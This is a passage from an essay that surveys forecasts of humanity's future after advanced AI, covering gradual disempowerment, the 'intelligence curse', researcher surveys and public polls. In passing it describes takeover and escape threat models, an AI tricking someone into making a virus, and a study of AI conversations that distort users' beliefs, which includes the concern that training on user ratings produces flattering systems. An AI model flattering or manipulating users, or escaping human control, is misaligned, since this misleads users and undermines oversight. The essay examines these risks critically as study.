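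Kulveit and his co-authors compare this state to countries that live on oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off by world standards and receive free schooling and health care. Moravec used the Gulf states as evidence that people can live contentedly on the work of others. Citizens of the Gulf states live in comfort but don't have much political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

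It is also uncertain how much of this is due to oil. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that a country can survive a change in where its money comes from, at least if it already has strong institutions.

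The oil states may be too encouraging an example in another respect, because their rulers still need engineers, clerks and soldiers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the shah's income, and within months he had fled the country. If the oilfields had run without workers, he would have kept that income.

### The intelligence curse

Economists call the harm that oil can do to a country the "resource curse". Drago and Laine (2025) adapt the name in *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that once AI makes ordinary people economically unnecessary, states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in them.

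Drago and Laine use the term "pyramid replacement" for how this would begin inside a large office-based company, which they picture as a pyramid with many junior employees at the bottom. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work slightly faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Few companies would dismiss everyone at once. Most would first hire fewer graduates and then none, and would later use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off the remaining juniors. As the systems improved, they would replace managers in the same way, until only the top executives were left. Some boards might eventually replace those too.

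At each stage, a company that kept its staff out of kindness would have higher costs than its competitors. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions, cautious managers and clients who prefer dealing with people could slow the process. They call the last stage their most speculative. The order matters politically because young people would lose their prospects well before executives felt threatened.

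Drago and Laine focus mainly on what powerful people would do once they no longer needed anyone else. Their scenario could therefore end with a small group in control, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but nobody would need to seize power. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that even the powerful could lose control.

### Prosperous or hungry

Writers disagree about how people would live at the end of the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a humanity that remains numerous and prosperous but has no real influence over civilisation's direction. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account set around 2049, describes elections that continue as usual while representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. Governments in this account rush to help each industry that visibly collapses, and so never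 deal with the slow underlying decline. A woman in such a country might have a pleasant flat, excellent medical care and a vote, but neither she nor her neighbours would have any influence over what was built around them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which machines displace people from paid work until people cannot afford to survive. Kulveit and his co-authors think the process could plausibly lead to human extinction, because a good human life takes a lot of land and energy that machines could use for something else. This could happen without anyone deciding to kill people, if food became too expensive and no institution had a strong enough reason to provide it.

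People who lose influence may later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore scores how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 to 1, and treats the chance that they have lost it for good as a separate quantity. People in a country under emergency rule might score close to 0 for a year and still be very likely to regain their influence.

Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that people could regain their influence, because they would need what they had lost. Citizens who wanted to restore human judges and officials would have to persuade a legislature without economic leverage and through media that machines produce. After a generation, few people might know how to do those jobs. A country that went ahead anyway would become less efficient than its rivals. In earlier cases of tyranny or collapse, help could come from abroad, but this loss would be worldwide.

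### Whether the owners would lose control too

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes the most detailed case against the paper. The author agrees that wages will disappear and that most people could lose their power, but argues that humans will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, these will stay low, as they do for Hanson's ems, and governments can tax them. On this view, the process would concentrate power among a few humans without disempowering humanity as a whole. The author guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI (AI whose goals and conduct match what people want) is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

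Kulveit replied that people can own something in name but have no say over it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes on behalf of the king, but unlike his medieval predecessors, he can't decide what to levy or how to spend the money. Likewise, a fund might hold shares for millions of people while AI managers make every decision about the companies.

One reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II fled abroad when an invading army arrived. The example shows that rulers can keep their titles long after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that people would let their power go without noticing.

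Property also becomes less secure when people have no other source of income. A worker can replace lost savings by earning more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position, with an income that depended on the state enforcing their claims.

The two sides also disagree about who controls a government now. The post's author thinks a few dozen people at the top of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies are in control, and finds it hard to see how they would all lose it. Kulveit thinks such people mostly serve the institutions they appear to lead. For example, a prime minister who ignores the needs of the state or the party soon loses the job. He expects government AI systems to serve the institution in the same way, with officials approving the results. If the systems instead obeyed the president personally, a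 republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

A system that served the state might pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people, if somebody had defined those purposes well. But ministries usually work towards things they can measure, and a system told to maximise growth and security could achieve both while people mattered less and less.

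The post also questions whether handing decisions to machines is bad at all. People are often selfish and badly informed, and aligned machines might govern better and give people more of what they want. This is a fair objection to treating every delegated decision as a loss, but it assumes that people could take the decision back if they disliked the results, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt.

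### Whether people would act in time

Gradual change gives people time to notice it. The post argues that truthful AI assistants would tell leaders that they were losing control, and that the leaders would have strong reasons to prevent this. Only a few governments and companies would have to agree to act, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking the agreement. Meanwhile, millions of AI researchers could work on any remaining flaws in the machines.

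The assistants would help only if people wanted to hear the truth. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence on this from about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The study looked for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or value judgements, or leading users to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate riskier conversations higher. Such ratings reflect what people enjoy in the moment, so a company that trains its systems on them could end up with systems that flatter users. The study measures single conversations, so it cannot show that humanity as a whole is losing influence, but it suggests a link between the two. Before machines compete with people directly, teams of people and machines will outcompete people working alone, and if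 the machine shapes what the team values, the most successful work will reflect human values less.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to argue the other side, using a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who hand more over to their machines get ahead of those who hand over less, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that machines deserve to inherit the world or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. Companies stop selling assistants that warn against this because the warnings make the companies look bad. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use machines that spend over 99% of what they produce on their own aims. The author found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because companies would want truthful machines for their own use.

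Agreements between countries could also fail over the more practical problem of verification. One country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code to be sure that the other would keep its word. The second country would refuse, for fear that the AI would pass its secrets to the first.

The pressure from competition depends on what happens to those who fall behind. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One grows by 20% a year, and the other, which keeps people in charge of important decisions, grows by 15%. After 20 years the first economy will be about 2.3 times as large as the second. If the countries trade peacefully and can defend themselves, the slower one may accept this difference. If the faster one can conquer it, the slower one has to give up its human decision-makers or risk being conquered. The paper would be more persuasive if it estimated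 how large such differences in growth are likely to be.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper leaves out ordinary politics. He says the paper describes only feedback loops that make matters worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects movements, countermovements and possibly major conflict before machines can replace most people, and he calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

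The paper's biggest omission is probably how people would act on what they expect to happen. Unemployed graduates can vote, and they are unlikely to wait until executives lose their jobs too before they oppose the change. But expectations could also speed it up, because students who believe that machines will soon do everything may not bother to train. Opposition works best early, while employers still need the people who would strike. A movement that formed only after the damage had become obvious would have much less leverage.

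### What people have proposed

Kulveit and his co-authors suggest measuring how much influence people still have in each area, reserving some decisions for humans, taxing automated production and giving people AI representatives. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence. They think even a perfectly loyal representative might not be enough, because it would be bargaining for someone with little to offer.

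Drago and Laine are more hopeful and propose three lines of work. Engineers would build defences against AI catastrophes, so that fear of them does not become a reason to centralise power. They would also develop tools that help people work instead of replacing them, and later AI systems that answer to individual users. Governments would make democratic institutions more responsive. Their own argument about the pyramid counts against the second proposal. If a machine works better without the analyst, a tool that keeps the analyst involved will lose customers unless the law or the tax system favours it.

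*Position* recommends that legislators pass a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, before governments lose interest in their citizens. The tax could fund a basic income, but it would also make the government more dependent on machines for revenue, and citizens would receive the money only as long as someone chose to send it.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. Nobody would then need a new handout each year. But if people spent the whole return while the economy grew, their share of total wealth would shrink, as it does for the humans in Hanson's scenario. They could live well, but companies would have very little reason to care what they thought. To keep their influence as well as their income, they would have to reinvest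 much of the return, and someone would have to make sure that the managers of their investments still answered to them.

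## How forecasts, surveys and critics have judged these visions

Nobody can yet check forecasts of how people will live after an intelligence explosion. But the forecasters also predicted when the machines would arrive, and some of those dates have passed.

### The dates so far

In 1993 Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and about four years remain until 2030. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and only 5.9% thought that superintelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The report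 adds that 22.3% thought machines could already match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample is small, but Vinge's window still looks reasonable.

The robots Moravec predicted are late. He expected the first generation by 2010, as big as people and able to vacuum, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, but in 2010 a household could buy a disc-shaped robot that vacuumed the floor. He expected the second generation, around 2020, to learn from rewards and penalties. Laboratory robots could do this by then, but home robots could not. He expected the third generation, around 2030, to train in simulated worlds. Engineers already train robots this way, and companies are trying out humanoid machines.

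Moravec expected machines to reason only in the fourth generation of robots, around 2040, but software without a body did so earlier. His schedule put reasoning last even though he had observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. If software can do office work before robots can clean an office, the voters in his pension scheme will have less warning than he assumed. His best prediction was about hardware. In 1998 he wrote that cheap machines would match the computing power of a human brain in the 2020s. He put that power at about 100 trillion instructions per second, roughly what an expensive graphics card could do a few years into the decade.

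Kurzweil made far more dated predictions than either of them, and he has graded some of them himself. He counted 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, and 127 of 147 (86%) in a longer list. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked other people to grade them. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he reports that the harshest group, from a site called Youtopia, judged 30% true and 57% false, and he concludes that Kurzweil cannot claim an accuracy above 50%. Armstrong was still fairly impressed, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions and guessing would have done much worse than 30%. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

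Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers graded. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with the rest undecided. The graders unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images. They gave their best marks to the predictions that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political problem.

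Perhaps Kurzweil is right about what will happen and wrong only about when. If he is ten years too early, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true by 2039. The Singularity, which he predicted in 2005 for 2045, would then arrive in 2055 or 2085 respectively. A rise in the number of correct predictions would need careful interpretation, though. Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in 2020 because of a pandemic.

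Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, has held up much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a harder test, in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours.

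Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes a special report on the singularity that *IEEE Spectrum* published in 2008. Most of its contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but nearly all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. The sceptics' forecast now looks far worse than anything Vinge wrote. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, explains some of this caution. Earlier researchers had promised too much and given the field a bad name, so academics avoided speculation while futurists reasoned from very abstract frameworks. The author recalls a stranger who opened a conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen, and was writing about the subject less than a decade later.

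### What a good date can show

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated much the same trends in computing and reached very different conclusions about people. If two hypotheses make an observation equally likely, the observation leaves the odds between them where they were:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation | merger) / P(observation | retirement).

Moravec and Kurzweil both deserve credit for predicting cheap computers with the power of a brain. But such computers are equally likely in Moravec's future, where humans live on pensions, and in Kurzweil's, where they merge with machines, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

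Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI into types, separating claims about what would follow from a certain kind of AI from claims about dates. One of their examples, from Hanson, is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can fully test such a claim until the condition is met. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applies a similar scheme to five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book.

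The order in which technologies arrive is better evidence about what will happen to people than any single date. Kurzweil's merger of humans and AI depends on brain interfaces keeping pace with AI, and Hanson's economy depends on brain emulation arriving before other human-level machines. Both technologies have fallen behind AI, which makes two of the more comfortable scenarios less likely, though it doesn't show what role people will have.

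### What AI researchers expect

Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* comes closest to asking experts the question directly. The firm, founded by the successionist Daniel Faggella, interviewed 32 AI researchers with doctorates. It reports that 63% thought humans would still have a role after machines far surpassed them and that 33% thought it could go either way. One respondent was sure humans would become irrelevant. These percentages fit 27 answers (17, 9 and 1), so five of the 32 apparently gave no usable answer.

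"A role" covers very different futures. About six respondents expected people to go on directing machines, some because they thought machines have no purposes of their own. About eight expected humans to occupy a niche among many kinds of intelligence. Hanson, one of the 32 respondents, said humans could be rich capitalists directing their spending from a distance. Emerj counts this as a role, although he describes such people as marginal in his own book. Emerj even puts the answer "Rich people will live comfortably. The poor will be ignored" under the heading that humans will matter. Joscha Bach was gloomier, and thought human minds could compete only by changing until nothing relevantly human remained. Respondents who expected a later singularity were more optimistic, but some of the groups Emerj compared contained only one or two people.

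*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics doubted explosive growth more than people at the leading companies did. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. If they are right, most people would not see those systems, much as the public in *AI 2027* hears about Agent-4 only through a leak.

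AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the largest series of surveys. It asks people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers give this a 50% chance of happening by the dates below.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
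| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people fell from 45 years to 18, which puts their arrival in 2042. But the researchers did not expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. This 56-year gap is very odd, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation. The trend may still mean something, since AI Impacts has kept asking the question, but neither date deserves much trust as a forecast.

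AI Impacts also asks researchers for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In 2024 they were 10% and 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only about two points. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

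Headlines often leave out half of this question, which combines what Chalmers calls extinction with the worst kinds of what he calls inferiority. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says coverage of the 2023 results repeated, in varying words, the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A respondent could have answered 5% while expecting everyone to live comfortably under machines they couldn't overrule, so the answers cannot show which outcome researchers expect.

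Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited to the 2024 survey replied. If everyone else had put the risk at zero, the average would be under 2%. That assumption is extreme, and most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the 2023 round, but people who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. On the other hand, the survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Their staff know more about the newest systems and also have a stake in believing that their work will change the world.

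Researchers are nonetheless divided over how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than today, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, since someone can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about a nearer problem.

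### What the public wants

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited visitors to its website to give their views on Tegmark's scenarios. It asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious and which of the twelve societies they preferred. It published charts of the first 14,866 responses. No large representative poll seems to have covered human prospects in such detail. But the respondents chose to take part, many presumably after reading Tegmark's book, so their favourite scenario would reflect the views of the book's audience rather than the general public, despite the large sample.

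An event at Harvard shows how unrepresentative such a sample can be. The organisers asked their audience a question adapted from AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably also more worried than most.

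Representative polls avoid this problem but ask simpler questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Most did not want human-level systems until developers could prove them safe and controllable. Nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development, according to the institute's full analysis (2025). Very few thought that superhuman AI would never come, but few expected expert-level AI to lead to it quickly, as it would in an intelligence explosion. The institute campaigns for regulation, which is a reason to check its results against other polls.

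Pollsters with no such campaign found much the same mood a year later:

- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
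- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
- A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.
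- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* sums up its own poll as a wish to slow development but not stop it.

The 73% and 33% figures are consistent, because people can be concerned about a threat without thinking it highly likely, as most buyers of fire insurance are. Some of the worry may also be temporary, since pollsters asked these questions in September and October 2026, when AI researchers were resigning in public and company leaders were calling for a slower pace.

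Tegmark's captive superintelligence and his surveillance state would both satisfy the demand for human control, but people who tell pollsters that humans should stay in control probably have neither in mind. Pollsters could learn more by asking which humans should be in control, and by having people choose between comfort and a say in decisions. These polls also cover only Americans, although the outcome would affect everyone.

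### The shape of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks that Moravec and Kurzweil retell the story found in Jewish and Christian apocalypses, writings that foretell the end of the present world. He calls their version "Apocalyptic AI" because it follows the same plot to an inevitable and good ending. In the religious writings, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom, where the faithful will live for ever in glorified bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, people suffer because their bodies make them forgetful and mortal. Evolution takes God's place, and the kingdom is cyberspace, where uploaded minds will live for ever and resurrect the dead by simulating them.

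Geraci argues that these ideas deserve scrutiny whether or not they are plausible, because they influence what governments and companies fund. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill and later founded Singularity University with money from Google. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind.

The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil very well and the others less well. Moravec's heaven takes resources to run, and its human residents survive on the charity of larger minds. Hanson expects most ems to work twelve hours a day for subsistence wages. Gradual disempowerment involves no final battle and no kingdom. Even a close fit does not make a forecast false, since people wished to fly long before the aeroplane made it possible. But the evidence for Kurzweil's forecast is thinnest for the parts that meet an old wish, namely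 personal survival and the return of the dead.

Geraci's most useful point is that the story leaves out other religious views of machines. In Japan, he writes, the Shinto tradition holds that rocks, trees and manufactured objects can have sacred power. Shinto priests often performed a ceremony when factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, although he doubted that anyone could be sure a robot would ever become conscious. On this view, a machine can have dignity and a place in the world without being a saviour or an heir. Geraci warns that scholars know little about how other religions might influence robotics, and a few ceremonies can't establish what a whole country expects. Still, the example is a reminder that the Western scenarios rarely describe people and machines getting used to each other while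 both stay roughly as they are.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials spell "TESCREAL". They argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of utopia through technology, and descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

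Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence comes out of this tradition. They say talk of utopia and extinction distracts from the people AI companies already harm, such as badly paid data workers, and helps the companies avoid responsibility. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, also tries to explain the industry's contradictions through its ideologies.

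The label covers people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on building it. Shared intellectual roots cannot explain that disagreement, and they have no bearing on whether a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Huxley's views on breeding, for example, do not affect whether a machine could escape the kind of confinement Vinge described.

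The history is more relevant to questions of value. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed intelligence and thought those they ranked highest should inherit the future. The argument that machines should replace humans because machines are more intelligent uses a similar ranking, with humans now at the bottom. Chalmers mentioned such an argument without endorsing it, and some successionists come close to making it. The history of eugenics doesn't refute the argument, but it shows what people have done with such rankings before, and it puts the burden on proponents to explain why intelligence should decide who gets to live.

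Gebru and Torres also make an argument separate from their points about ancestry. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because it has a stated use, but nobody can run such tests on a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore recommend systems with a narrow, defined purpose. This points to another missing future, an ordinary country that uses specialised AI for medicine and weather forecasts and builds nothing more general. Tegmark's four scenarios without superintelligence do not include it. Competition might make such a country unstable, as Vinge thought, but that would be a reason to include the scenario and examine it.

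### Vivid stories and likely ones

After hearing Chalmers lecture on the singularity, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci concluded that Chalmers read too much science fiction. On the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he complained that extrapolating a trend is a bad way to predict anything whose causes nobody understands. He also objected that Chalmers refused to define his terms and allowed for so many "defeaters", or obstacles, that his argument ruled nothing out. Chalmers's published article partly answers these complaints by defining three levels of AI and sorting the obstacles into kinds. Pigliucci's confidence that machines were nowhere near intelligent now looks mistaken. But his suspicion that people accept these ideas because they have seen them on a screen should be tested more carefully than either man tested it.

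In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can never be more likely together than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story feel more believable.

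A reader who finds the officials in *AI 2027* convincing may come to think the whole sequence likely, even though each added detail makes it less so. Every scenario in this field has this effect. Critics also object when details are missing. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims need to be falsifiable so that they don't resemble religious arguments. According to the report, some people in AI reject the extinction forecast partly because it has so few details. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gives one possible route, in which an AI tricks a person into making a deadly virus. The biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing replies that a virus is like a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole.

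Xing's objection lowers the chance of that route and of others that need the same laboratory work. It would lower the overall chance of extinction much less if there were many unrelated routes. A scenario can show that one path is coherent, and critics can test its steps, but the probability of an outcome includes every path that leads to it. Forecasters who publish a scenario ought to give the outcome's total probability separately.

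Vividness may do more harm by hiding dull futures than by exaggerating exciting ones. A film-maker can show robots killing everyone, but a tax base that slowly stops depending on voters is hard to film. Polls suggest that the public is less easily led than this implies. In the ABC News poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. AI researchers show the same pattern. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. (These figures measure worry, which mixes how likely something is with how bad and how near it seems.)

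### How good a surviving future would be

Many of these surveys ask whether humanity will survive or keep control. In August 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, began a series of essays called "Better Futures", which asks how good the future would be if it did. They treat the expected value of the future as a product:

chance of surviving × value of the future if people survive.

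The second number runs from 0%, for a future no better than extinction, to 100%, for the best future that people could realistically achieve. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would be worth 10% on average, the product is 8%. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

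The example depends on the 10%, which looks far too low for a world without poverty or disease. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that such a world could still miss most of the possible value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating vast numbers of conscious machines. They think value is more like a product of many factors than a sum. If a civilisation gets five independent factors half right, it achieves half the possible value under a sum but only 1/32, or about 3%, under a product. Someone who thinks a free and happy world of ten billion people is already nearly as good as a world can be will reject this and still care mostly about survival.

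The standard distinguishes scenarios that the usual questions group together. Humans survive under both Tegmark's zookeeper and his benevolent dictator, but the zoo might score close to zero or below it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* might score well or badly depending on what the committee does with its power after 2030, when the story ends. MacAskill also argues that institutions run by advanced AI could make early decisions last for an extremely long time. If so, a mediocre future in which people can still revise those decisions may be worth more than a pleasant one in which they can't.

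The standard is impartial, which limits its use to the people whose future it judges. It concerns what Chalmers calls objective value and leaves open who should enjoy the good future. A world in which happy machines had replaced humanity could score higher than one in which people lived comfortably on pensions, even though those people would have good reason to oppose being replaced.
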